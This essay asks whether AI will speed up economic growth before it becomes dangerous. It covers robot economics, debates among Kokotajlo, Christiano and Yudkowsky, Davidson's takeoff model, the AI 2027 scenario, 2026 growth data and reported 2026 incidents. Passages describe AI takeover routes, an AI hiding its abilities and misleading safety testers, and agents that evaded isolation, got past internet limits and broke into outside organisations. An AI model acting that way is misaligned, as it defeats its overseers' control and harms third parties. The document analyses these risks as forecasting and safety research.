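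The other method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three shifts at twice the usual speed would do $240,000 worth of work a year and might cost $100,000 to make, so it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories quickly is expensive, which lengthens the payback time to one or two years, but cheap AI labour in design and management shortens it to about one year. The researchers give this method less weight, and in one passage they more cautiously put the likely doubling time at a few years.

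Both calculations assume that AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies. This is the largest assumption, given how robots perform now. The calculations also assume that all output goes into making more robots. In a discussion of the estimate, one of the researchers acknowledged that people consume about 80% of what the economy produces today, and that doubling would take five times as long if they continued to. But an economy that doubled every five years would still grow about 15% a year, well above the 9% needed for economic acceleration.

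The small initial number of robots would cause a longer delay. By Forethought's count, manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids by 2025. About 75 million Americans work in the physical occupations that earn 40% of wages. If each robot did as much as one person, the number of robots would have to double nine or ten times to match those workers, which would take nearly a decade at one doubling a year. If each did the work of six people, seven doublings would be enough. Car factories could shorten that time by switching to robots, as they switched to tanks and aircraft in the Second World War.

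Manufacturing also gets cheaper with practice. Forethought's researchers expect, based on other industries, that the number of robots will double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, the first nine doublings would take a little over five years, instead of nine years at the initial rate.

The need for materials, energy and permits could slow growth. Forethought's researchers argue that no shortage of materials has ever stopped the world economy from growing, because firms have found substitutes, used less or improved their mines. But firms made these changes while the economy grew by a few per cent a year. The International Energy Agency has found that a new mine takes about 16 years on average from discovery to production. An industry that doubled every year would grow more than 60,000-fold in that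 time, so it would need more than existing mines could supply long before new ones opened, unless AI made exploration and construction much faster.

Running the robots would take a manageable amount of energy at first. If 75 million robots each drew 500 watts continuously, they would use about 37 gigawatts, or 8% of average US electricity consumption. Making the steel, chips and batteries for them would take much more. After many doublings in the number of robots, heat and sunlight would limit growth, but Forethought's researchers calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power about 100 trillion robots as energy-efficient as the human body.

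Permits could be a bigger obstacle in the early years. US power plants completed in 2023 had typically waited about five years between asking for a grid connection and starting to operate, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and better robots wouldn't make public hearings any shorter. Governments can waive such rules, though, and a country that feared a rival's robot industry would have a strong reason to do so. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years for a time under ordinary laws, but each was a small industry drawing on a much larger economy for parts. Making enough robots to replace half of all labour would eventually require expanding that whole economy.

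Chinese manufacturer UBTech has opened a factory where humanoid robots assemble other humanoids, according to Rzeczpospolita. Assembly is only one step in making a robot, and doing the whole process without people would also require automating the mines, steelworks and chip plants that supply the factory.

### Work that people keep by choice

Some work may stay human even if machines can do it better. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, yet people still pay to watch human champions and take little interest in matches between computers. Religion may be similar. In 2023 the psychologist Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues published a study of worshippers who heard sermons from robots, including an android at a Buddhist temple in Kyoto. The worshippers found robots less credible than human preachers and were less committed to their religion afterwards. But those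 robots were crude, and people who grow up with capable machines may feel differently.

The law can also reserve work for people. In 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing psychotherapy but allowed therapists to use it for administrative tasks. Judges need public authority as well as good judgement, and many people would object to a machine sending someone to prison, even if its decisions were more consistent than a human judge's.

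Lists of such jobs differ because they answer different questions. One informal classification assumes that AI outperforms people at all mental and physical work, and lists jobs for which employers and customers would still choose a person. It includes nannies, hospice carers and religious leaders for the human contact they provide, artists for the experience behind their work, and judges, executives and military commanders because people may refuse to let AI make final decisions. It also includes plumbers and violin makers because robots that could do their work may cost too much. For therapy, it offers a guess that AI might handle 80–90% of requests, with human therapists becoming a luxury.

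The classification puts judges, executives and commanders in one group, but in Restrepo's terms judging may be supplementary work, while company and military decisions are likely bottlenecks. Asking both why people might keep a job and whether growth needs more of it separates jobs that look alike on either list:

| Work | Why people might keep it | Would growth need ever more of it? |
|---|---|---|
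| Worship, live performance | Audiences want a person | No |
| Judging criminal cases | Law and public authority | No |
| Nursing, childcare | Trust and touch, as well as dexterity | Partly, as populations age and grow richer |
| Running companies | Distrust of AI, legal responsibility | Yes for the decisions, no for the post |
| Plumbing, construction | Robots are worse or cost more | Yes |

A factory can double its output without any more sermons or concerts, so this kind of work doesn't restrict the rest of the economy. It can still lower measured growth, because its share of spending may grow through Baumol's cost disease. Suppose the amount of such work never changes, while everything else grows by 30% a year. Total output then grows by 28.5% if human work takes 5% of spending, and by 15% if it takes half. Growth falls below 9% only if that share passes 70%.

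A society could therefore keep human priests, judges and musicians for as long as it liked and still see economic growth accelerate. Care is the most uncertain case, because it already employs a large part of the workforce and people want more of it as they get older and richer. If patients insisted on human nurses for everything, care could take up much of the labour that other physical work needed. But they might accept machines for lifting, cleaning and record-keeping, and want a person mainly for company and difficult conversations.

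## Could AI become dangerous before the economy accelerates?

A society could let growth accelerate while keeping human priests and judges, but it might lose control of AI before that happens. AI may need fewer abilities to escape human control than to transform the economy. Kokotajlo made this case in December 2020 in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argued that the point of no return could come years before world output starts growing faster, years after, or at about the same time, but that it would probably come before.

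### Two sets of abilities and two delays

Growth accelerates once AI can do enough useful work and firms have had time to adopt it. People permanently lose control once AI can defeat or get around anyone who would stop it, and has had time to do so. People could lose control before growth accelerates, even if AI gains the economically useful abilities first. Suppose AI becomes able to transform the economy in 2030, but firms need six years to adopt it. If AI becomes able to take over in 2033 and needs only a year to do so, people lose control in 2034, two years before growth accelerates in 2036.

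Kokotajlo's main point is that AI need not become dangerous around the time that economic growth accelerates. Anyone who uses growth as a measure of danger has to show that AI gains the abilities needed for each at about the same time, and that those abilities take about as long to speed up growth as to create danger. This is a good reason to distrust growth as a measure, but it doesn't show which event comes first.

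He lists many routes to a point of no return and argues that danger probably comes first because only one of them has to be quick. If five independent routes each had a 10% chance of coming before faster growth, there would be a 41% chance that at least one did. But the routes are far from independent, because several require an AI that can plan over long periods without being caught. If AI acquires that ability late, all of those routes come late.

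### Why a takeover might require less

New AI abilities tend to appear first in systems that are very expensive to run. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a single system advising a political faction could be worth a million dollars a day. To speed up growth, though, AI has to be cheaper than the millions of people whose work it takes over. In another of his examples, a human-level AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought. An average US worker costs an employer roughly $50 an hour, so this AI would have to become about 200 times cheaper before most firms would use it. That would take nearly five years if its cost fell threefold every year, and a little over two years if it fell tenfold.

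This gap may never open, because developers need far more computing power to train a model than to run it. In an example from Davidson's work on takeoff, a tenth of the computing power that trained the first human-level AI is enough to run 100 million copies of it, so developers could run it at large scale from the start. A large gap is more likely if AI does its best work only when it spends a very long time on each problem, because each answer would then take a lot of computing power.

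Even cheap AI would take time to transform the economy. Firms would have to design and test new products, build factories, and compete with established companies whose factories are already paid for. Kokotajlo thinks a political or military takeover could be quicker. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec empire in about two years, for example, though many wars take longer.

If an AI's developer had used a faulty safety method, the AI might not have to conquer anyone, only persuade the people in charge that the method had worked and that its critics were paranoid. Many respected people would probably be saying so already. In 2020 Kokotajlo described the opposition as a tiny group of researchers and bloggers, but governments and the heads of AI companies now discuss the danger openly, so an AI would have more people to win over. But if officials relied on a company's own safety tests, misleading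 a few testers might be enough.

Some of Kokotajlo's routes don't require an AI with goals of its own. A company that dismissed the risk could use its latest models to win the public argument. Persuasive AI could also damage public debate so badly that societies could no longer agree on what to do. This could happen quickly, because persuasion spreads through websites and apps that already exist. But such damage is less clearly a point of no return, since debate can recover.

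The owners of advanced AI might also refuse to sell it. In a cold war, governments could reserve the best systems for weapons and intelligence, so growth would stay slow even though the technology to speed it up existed. A private company would find this harder, because it has to sell something to pay for its chips. But it could sell a weaker model and keep the strongest for its own research.

Kokotajlo sketches a dilemma for anyone who still wants to use growth as a warning. If AI acquires all the strategically important skills at about the same time, it may go from unimportant to overwhelming before firms can react. If it acquires them separately, the dangerous ones could come before or after the useful ones. But the skills could also come separately in a predictable order, since companies develop the abilities that customers pay for, and few customers want an AI that seizes power. However,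 customers do want AI that can plan, negotiate, persuade and write software, and all of those skills would help in a takeover.

### European conquest before industrial growth

Kokotajlo uses the rise of the European empires as a historical example. By 1700 they directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans. World output still seemed to be on the same trend as in ancient times, and its growth didn't clearly pick up until about 1850. He thinks European dominance was already hard to prevent by 1700. Christiano described a slow takeoff as the industrial revolution sped up 10 to 100 times. At that speed, the 150 years from 1700 to 1850 would shrink to between 18 months and 15 years.

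The example works best for Mexico and Peru, where small Spanish forces overthrew large empires in the 1520s and 1530s without industrial technology. The Spaniards had help from European diseases, which killed a large part of the population, and from tens of thousands of local allies at the siege of the Aztec capital. An AI could also find human allies, which strengthens the comparison, but the epidemics weaken it because they were an advantage the Spaniards had not planned.

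Asia and Africa fit the argument much less well. In 1700 the Mughal emperor Aurangzeb ruled most of India and had recently defeated the English East India Company in a war. China was a great power, and Europeans held little of Africa beyond a few coasts. According to the historian Daniel Headrick's *The Tools of Empire* (1981), Europeans occupied or controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800, 67% in 1878 and more than 84% in 1914. So more than half of the expansion by area came after 1800, when Europeans had steamships, railways and much better guns.

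The history shows that one group can gain decisive power over others long before world growth speeds up, but not that this is the usual order. Kokotajlo warned against relying heavily on such analogies, and he later wrote that he took seriously an objection Christiano had raised to this one.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return, according to the review that Kokotajlo later added to *Against GDP as a metric*. In response to the point about delayed adoption, Christiano argued that developers can improve and release AI products much faster than companies could develop products in the past. Firms could therefore use one generation of AI to raise output in the months or years before a much better one existed.

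Christiano had defended the wider view in a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to warn that AI could destroy humanity. They argued over Christiano's 2018 essay on takeoff speeds (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Christiano expected AI to become gradually more useful in each field until its output matched people's, and then to take about a year, rather than a few weeks, to double its impact.

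He also expected every dangerous system to have a slightly weaker predecessor. If one AI could make itself superintelligent in a day, an AI built years earlier could have done it in a month, and would have done so first. Companies would therefore have been selling similar systems for years by the time AI could escape control. Christiano imagined Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, with AI revenue probably in the trillions, and thought Google and its peers might make up 10–20% of the US economy. He thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before a catastrophe, but conceded that this might come too late to help.

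### Yudkowsky's opposite picture

Yudkowsky expected growth to continue at about 5% a year, which he took to be the current rate, until AI suddenly killed everyone. One of his reasons was that regulation would keep useful AI out of the economy but would not hold back an AI that was seizing power. He said that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the time after that goes on bureaucracy, so an AI that designed one in an hour would save almost no time. He also argued that perfect translation software would still leave barriers to trade and migration in place.

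Christiano answered that AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and many other things. Some governments might block all this, but he thought it unlikely that every government would. Competition between countries supports his view, since a rival growing at 10% a year would put pressure on a government to relax its rules. Driverless cars provide mixed evidence. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky seriously said that AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car. Passengers can now hire driverless taxis in many US cities, so regulators did allow the technology, but it took many years.

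Yudkowsky's other main reason was that small improvements can have sudden effects. In a nuclear reactor, if each split atom causes an average of 0.999 others to split, the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 it keeps growing. He thought AI that improves itself could behave the same way.

Concealment could have a threshold too. An AI that could hide only 95% of its plans would do nothing, because people would catch it, but it could act once it could hide everything. Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which an AI's IQ doubles every six months and has reached 200, but the AI needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would destroy humanity. Its best strategy is to spend a year appearing less capable than it is. During that year, the economy would grow more slowly than the AI's real abilities allowed.

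Yudkowsky's favourite evidence for sudden change was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Their ancestors separated about seven million years ago, 1.4% of the 500 million years since complex animals became common. The same share of AI's history since 1955 is about one year. If AI went from chimpanzee level to human level in a year, it would probably not have time to double world output before reaching human level. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent technology, so a small change could suddenly make their descendants much better at it. He argued that AI companies, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful and will find most of the easy improvements as they go.

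This reply is convincing for abilities that companies measure and sell, such as programming, but less so for concealment, which is hard to measure and which no company tries to improve. AI could become steadily more useful while the danger from it stayed low for years and then rose suddenly.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a bet that would settle the matter, because Christiano could win before a catastrophe and Yudkowsky mostly couldn't. One possible bet was on Codex, OpenAI's 2021 coding model. Christiano guessed that its value might start below $10 million a year and then double annually, and Yudkowsky said he might bet on anything except that. At that rate, $10 million in 2021 would have grown to $160 million in 2025. By the end of 2025, two newer coding products, Cursor and Claude Code, each had revenue of more than $1 billion a year, according to their makers. Christiano's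 guess was far too low for AI coding in general, but his broader prediction held up, since AI was earning large sums while people were still in control.

### How much warning would growth give?

Even if growth accelerates before AI becomes dangerous, the gap may be short. A comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple way to estimate it. The commenter is almost certainly Christiano, because he calls the essay that proposed the four-year test his own. In his model, AI can replace people completely, so world output is what people produce plus what AI produces.

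Suppose people always produce 100 units a year, and AI produces 1.2 units at first and three times as much every year.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
| 1 | 3.6 | 103.6 | 2% |
| 2 | 10.8 | 110.8 | 7% |
| 3 | 32.4 | 132.4 | about 20% |
| 4 | 97.2 | 197.2 | about 50% |
| 5 | 291.6 | 391.6 | about 100% |

Output roughly doubles between years 4 and 5. Annual growth passes 9% soon after year 2, which gives people about two years' warning before that doubling begins. But they might mistake this faster growth for an economic recovery. World output grew by about 6% in 2021 as countries recovered from the pandemic, and Yudkowsky wanted to exclude that kind of recovery from any bet.

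When annual growth passes 9%, AI produces only about a seventh as much as people do. Faster growth would therefore give some warning while AI was still a fairly small part of the economy. The warning would be short because AI's output is tripling every year, and slow adoption could remove the warning altogether. If firms were always two years behind the best available AI, that AI could already produce more than all the world's people by the time growth passed 9%.

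In this example, output rises 1.95-fold in the four years before the one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff narrowly counts as fast by Christiano's test. If people's output grew by 3% a year, the takeoff would narrowly count as slow. The test can therefore classify two worlds differently even when AI develops the same way in both.

That helps explain why Christiano changed his estimate. In the comment, he raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%, but almost all of that probability was for worlds close to the boundary. He put the chance of something like a sudden leap from weak AI to overwhelming AI below 10%, and said it had been falling. So he had moved closer to Yudkowsky's view on whether output would pass the test, but not on how AI would develop.

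Christiano thought real takeoffs would probably be slower than the model suggests, partly because people working with AI would raise output earlier. He saw perhaps a 30% chance that AI's weakness at long tasks would keep people useful enough, for long enough, to make the takeoff clearly slow. Chip shortages would also slow AI's growth, and investors could not keep increasing their spending as fast as before.

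On the other hand, he argues that only a small minority of people work on improving AI, but perhaps half of all AI systems could. AI progress might therefore speed up when AI does the work of millions of people rather than billions. Ten million AI workers would add only about 0.3% to a world workforce of roughly 3.5 billion, too little to notice in the growth figures.

Governments could get their warning from something other than growth. *Against GDP as a metric* proposes defining a slow takeoff by five conditions in the period before the point of no return:

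- smaller AI failures happen first, and people can learn from them;
- the most important AI systems differ from one another;
- many people are alarmed about AI;
- many projects are close to the lead;
- the world is already changing quickly in strange ways.

All five conditions could be true while output was still growing at 3% a year, if weaker AI was already very profitable but had not yet spread through the economy. They bear more directly on safety than growth does, but they are much harder to measure.

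### Davidson's three years

Davidson's 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, turns the gradual view into a detailed model. It assumes that AI systems trained with more effective compute can do more tasks. Davidson estimated that training AI to do all cognitive tasks would take between 10 and a billion times as much effective compute as training AI to do 20% of them. His estimates clustered around 10,000 times.

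Davidson then modelled how fast effective compute would grow. Impressive AI attracts investment, which pays for larger training runs. AI also takes over part of the research into chips and algorithms, so both improve faster. In the middle estimate, AI goes from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years. To cover a 10,000-fold gap in that time, effective compute would have to grow more than 20-fold a year. He expected AI to become far better than people at nearly all cognitive work within another year.

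Davidson's model includes bottlenecks in research, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.67. Erdil and Barnett expected a software feedback loop to fizzle out with a similar elasticity. Davidson's model can still produce an acceleration because the supply of chips also grows, whereas they held it fixed.

Three years would leave little time for growth to come first, since the model covers what AI could do, not what firms use it for. The growth models give a rough idea of the difference. Suppose that cognitive labour accounts for a third of the economy, as Jones and Tonetti assumed, and that displaced workers stay idle. With ordinary growth of 3% included, going from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks would produce this much annual growth:

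| Time firms take to automate the tasks | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 8% | 15% |
| 10 years | 4.5% | 6.5% |

If firms took ten years to adopt AI, growth would stay below 9%, even though AI could do all cognitive work, including strategy and research, after three years. These figures exclude robots and any extra output from displaced workers who find other jobs, either of which would raise growth.

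Davidson's numbers are educated guesses, and his middle estimate for AI able to do all cognitive work was 2043, later than many forecasts made since. His model assumes that AI improves smoothly with effective compute, so the three-year estimate doesn't apply if Yudkowsky is right that a new kind of AI could suddenly need much less of it. The model also leaves out AI systems that hide their abilities or seize power, so it can't be used to date the point of no return.

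### AI 2027

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI becomes dangerous before economic growth accelerates. A fictional US company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. By March 2027 its AI writes software better than any person, and within months it does AI research better too. In September the company finds evidence that its best system, Agent-4, is working against it. The news leaks in October, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using the system.

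In one of the scenario's two endings, the company slows down and builds safer systems. In the other, it keeps using Agent-4, which designs a more powerful successor loyal to Agent-4. Robot factories then spread quickly and the economy booms, until the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In this ending, growth accelerates after the point of no return but before the catastrophe is visible, so people watching the economy would see the boom as good news.

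In February 2026 the same group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as predicted, while most of the other predictions were on track. If everything continued at that pace, the superhuman programmer would arrive in about March 2028 instead of March 2027, and superintelligence in the spring of 2029 instead of at the end of 2027.

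The group graded its own predictions, and 2025 was the easiest year to predict. Results from 2025 can't test the important claim, which is that automated research will speed itself up dramatically in 2027. A slower pace would delay the danger, but it could still arrive before the economy accelerates. Firms would have another year or so to adopt weaker AI, which is useful but shorter than many estimates of how long adoption takes.

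### Forethought's three paths

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) asks more broadly which big change AI will cause first. It compares three possible paths:

- **A silent intelligence explosion.** AI has modest effects until a breakthrough leads rapidly to superintelligence.
- **A turbocharged economy.** AI speeds up many industries, and people learn by trial and error to manage AI agents before an intelligence explosion begins.
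- **Better or worse collective thinking.** AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and cooperate, before it can act independently on a large scale.

The silent explosion resembles Yudkowsky's picture, and the turbocharged economy resembles Christiano's. Forethought's researchers think the silent explosion gets too much attention, partly because it is easier to imagine than a world that weaker AI has already changed. They argue that technology rarely improves in huge jumps, that current AI seems nearly able to cause important changes, and that people can adopt new technology quickly once it is good enough. The newsletter version, *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, notes that about a billion people were using chatbots weekly three years after ChatGPT appeared.

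These are good reasons to expect AI to change the world before superintelligence exists, but not necessarily to expect growth of 9% a year. A billion people could rely on chatbots for news and advice, with large effects on politics, while output grew at its usual rate. The third path could also make the point of no return come earlier or later. Reliable AI forecasts might help governments recognise the danger and agree to slow down, even if growth had not yet accelerated. Manipulative AI could leave people unable to respond, as Kokotajlo feared.

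Forethought also argues that people can influence the order. Governments and funders could speed up applications that help people cooperate or make safety research easier, and put less effort into work that leads directly to superintelligence. Its researchers are more confident that the order matters than about which path is most likely.

### Four orders of automation

Even if AI takes over leadership and research last, growth will accelerate before AI becomes dangerous only if people keep those jobs for longer than firms take to adopt AI for other work. Suppose adoption takes five years. If AI can do most ordinary work in 2030 and can run companies and research projects by 2032, firms will still be three years from finishing adoption, and AI could become dangerous before growth accelerates.

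Automating all office work at once would be riskier. AI would learn to plan and persuade as it learned to do accounts, while physical work would limit how much output could rise. Growth could still accelerate before AI became dangerous if firms adopted AI very quickly, or if an AI could not take control without robots to maintain the power stations and chip factories it depended on. However, an AI could get people to do that work by paying, persuading or threatening them until it had robots.

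| Order | What probably comes first | Assumption that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership and research last | Growth | Firms adopt AI for most other work before AI can do these jobs, and output can rise without automating them |
| AI research first | Danger | Automated research keeps speeding itself up and produces AI with broad abilities, not just better software |
| All office work together, physical work last | Danger | AI can gain power through people, without waiting for robots |
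| Gradual automation of all kinds of work | Growth, perhaps by only two years | Firms keep up with what AI can do, and no single ability, such as concealment, lets AI take over early |

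## By late 2026, had faster growth or dangerous behaviour come first?

By late 2026, world output was still growing at about its usual rate, so faster growth had not come first. AI agents had broken into the computers of real organisations without permission. Whether this means dangerous behaviour came first depends on how closely the break-ins resemble an attempt to take power.

### Growth near its usual rate

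The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, after 3.5% in 2025, according to Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026). Investment in AI partly offset the damage from war in the Middle East, which had pushed up oil prices. 32 countries accounted for 95% of world growth, down from 54 in April.

Growth looked stronger in the United States, where output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% between July and September, revised up from a first estimate of 3.4% (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). An annual rate is how much output would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year. Output actually grew by 1.1% in those three months, and single quarters vary a lot. The annual rate was 2.5% in the first quarter and 2.2% in the second (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP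 Price Index*, 2026), and only 0.2% at the end of 2025. Over all four quarters, output grew by about 2.3%. The latest figure may change again, because the revision came largely from new data on software prices (The Rio Times, *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%*, 2026).

Productivity, or output per hour of work, rose by 2.1% in US businesses outside farming over the year to the third quarter. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives an average of 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. The improvement is real, but the later period began three years before ChatGPT appeared. In 2024, when AI was much weaker, productivity rose faster, by 3.2%, according to the Polish newspaper Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026). The 2.1% figure predates the upward revision to output, which will probably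 add a few tenths of a point.

| Measure | Growth per year | Time to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| World output, 2026 (IMF forecast) | 3.1% | 23 years |
| US output, year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% | 30 years |
| US output, third quarter of 2026 alone | 4.3% | 16 years |
| US output per hour, year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | 33 years |
| Economic acceleration | 9% | 8 years |

### Building data centres and using AI

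Building a data centre adds to output as soon as work starts, whatever its chips are later used for. Using AI adds to output only if it helps firms produce more or better things. Christiano and Kokotajlo were arguing about growth from using AI, but most of AI's visible effect on growth so far has come from building data centres.

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of US output in early 2026, up from 0.7%. This investment adds extra growth only while its share of output is rising, because at a constant share it would grow no faster than the rest of the economy.

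Much of the equipment also comes from abroad, and gross domestic product (GDP) counts only what a country produces. Federal Reserve economists estimated that AI investment contributed 0.75 percentage points to US growth before subtracting imports but only 0.14 points after, Axios reports. In the third quarter of 2026, AI-related imports again roughly offset the contribution of AI investment, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026).

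The boom also has indirect effects. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* attributes much of the growth in consumer spending to richer households whose stocks had risen. It also argues that AI is taking resources from other investment. Builders in parts of the country could not find enough workers, and investment in structures other than data centres had been falling since the start of 2025. Computer prices, which had fallen for decades, rose at an annual rate of 13.1%. These shortages are a small example of how a limited stock of capital can hold back growth.

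There is less evidence of growth from using AI. US output rose by 2.2% in 2025 while employment hardly grew, possibly because AI was making workers more productive. But The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (2026) notes that output has outgrown employment by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of the years since 1950.

### What the statistics miss

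Official figures do understate AI's contribution. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) estimates that they made US growth look about 0.3 percentage points too low over the year to August 2026. The cause is the way Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, makes and sells its products. In Epoch AI's simplified example:

1. Nvidia designs a chip in the United States and pays foreign contractors $10,000 to make it.
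2. It sells the chip abroad to a foreign server maker for $40,000.
3. The server maker builds it into a server and sells it to a US data centre for $50,000.

Nvidia has added $30,000 of value. US statisticians count $50,000 of investment and subtract $50,000 of imports, for a net of zero. They should also count $30,000 of exports, but customs records cover only goods that cross the US border, and Nvidia sells the chip while it is abroad. The contractors don't pay for Nvidia's designs either, so there is no export of intellectual property to record. The US statistics agency confirmed to Epoch AI that it has no source of data on such sales. Taiwan, where much of the manufacturing happens, correctly leaves Nvidia's share out of its output, so the value is missing from world output too.

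Nobody can observe the missing amount directly, so Epoch AI estimated it from Nvidia's US operating profit. That profit does appear in gross domestic income, which adds up what people and companies earn. Gross domestic income grew at an annual rate of 4.4% in the third quarter, according to The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026), almost the same as GDP. But one quarter is a poor test because income figures have large errors of their own.

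Correcting the error would raise US growth over the past year from about 2.3% to 2.6%. The United States is roughly a quarter of the world economy, so world growth would rise by less than 0.1 percentage points. The missing value also comes from selling chips rather than using them. If Nvidia's profits kept growing at the same pace, the error would approach two percentage points a year by the end of 2028, and official US growth of 7% could then mean actual growth of nearly 9%.

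Economists have identified other gaps in the official figures. Fortune (2025) reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI had added $160 billion to US output since 2022, of which the official figures had included only $45 billion. Brookings' *Counting AI* adds that the statistics count much of what firms spend on reorganising around AI as a running cost instead of an investment, and that they leave out the value of free AI tools.

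Falling prices are harder to deal with. Americans spend about $250 billion a year on AI computing, according to research summarised in Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026), but each dollar buys more as chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, so a firm that spends the same amount as the year before may get 13 times as much AI work. That work is not 13 times as valuable, for the same reason that unlimited free software would add only about 2% to output.

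None of these gaps is nearly large enough to hide an economic acceleration. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so if it were growing at 9% while the statistics showed 3%, they would be missing about another $7 trillion every year. Goldman Sachs found a gap of $115 billion, for one country, over about three years.

### From capability to final output

AI companies still earn very little compared with the size of the world economy. Reuters, citing one unnamed source, reported that Anthropic's revenue had passed an annual rate of $65 billion by the end of July 2026. In September, Axios, also citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion. Neither figure is audited, and both extrapolate a full year's revenue from a short period. Together they come to about 0.1% of world output. The total leaves out Google and other sellers of AI, and customers may gain much more from AI than they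 pay for it.

AI revenue is growing very fast, however. OpenAI's annualized revenue more than tripled, from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. In the simple model in which AI's output triples every year, economic growth passes 9% when AI produces about a seventh as much as people do. Starting from 0.1% of world output, that would take about four and a half years. This extrapolates the recent pace and is unlikely to come true, since revenue would then be about $17 trillion a year.

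Adoption is slower. The share of US firms telling the Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026. At that pace, half of firms would be using it by early 2031. The Census figure counts a small shop the same as a bank, and it doesn't measure how much a firm uses AI. In a survey of 1,106 employed Americans by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five said AI now did work they had once given to a colleague or contractor, which suggests that AI is already replacing some human labour.

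A shortage of chips probably isn't the main obstacle to faster growth. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33–171 million copies of a leading AI agent at once. Working day and night, these copies would put in as many hours as 140–700 million full-time employees. Their effect on output depends on whether firms can find useful work that the agents do well.

Software development shows how a large gain in one task can shrink before it reaches customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to a September 2026 summary from MIT Sloan. Programmers also have to decide what to build, test it and agree on changes, and AI had apparently not sped up this work as much. In the formula for bottlenecks, a 2.8-fold increase in coding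 likewise raises releases by 30% if coding is a little over a third of the work of producing a release and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. Downloads may also be limited by how much time users have to try new software.

### Agents that acted without permission

The most serious known incident began as a test of hacking ability. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking the test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, which investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning, reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

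Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during incorrectly set up tests going back to April. Harmful software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. That month, an agent OpenAI was training got past limits on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press reported that other OpenAI agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

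Both companies stopped some of their work:

- **August, OpenAI.** It paused part of the training that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.
- **August, Anthropic.** It halted hacking tests that involved outside systems and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.
- **September, OpenAI.** It paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any other running of them, that involved the use of tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Days later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

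### Were these early cases of classic AI risk?

The July attack has several features of classic AI risk. The agents went beyond their instructions, got around the barriers between them and attacked an organisation that had no part in the test. Hundreds of them took part, so the attack was not the work of one faulty agent. OpenAI did not identify them as the likely attackers until a week after the attack ended.

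METR's account of the agents' motive makes the incident weaker evidence of dangerous behaviour. The agents seemed to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, even more than to steal the answers. They were already taking a hacking test, so breaking into a computer was much closer to their assigned task than it would have been for an agent doing a company's accounts. There was also no lasting loss of control. Anthropic's incidents are even weaker evidence, because an agent in a badly configured test may not be able to tell a real organisation from a practice target.

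But a modest motive is only partly reassuring, because Carlsmith's argument applies even if AI wants power only as a means to another end. An agent that breaks into a company to learn how its work will be scored is already using unauthorised access in this way. A more capable agent might take much more control for an equally trivial reason. The July attack is therefore best understood as a warning of classic AI risk. It would have been a clear case if the agents had tried to keep their access or to prevent OpenAI from stopping them.

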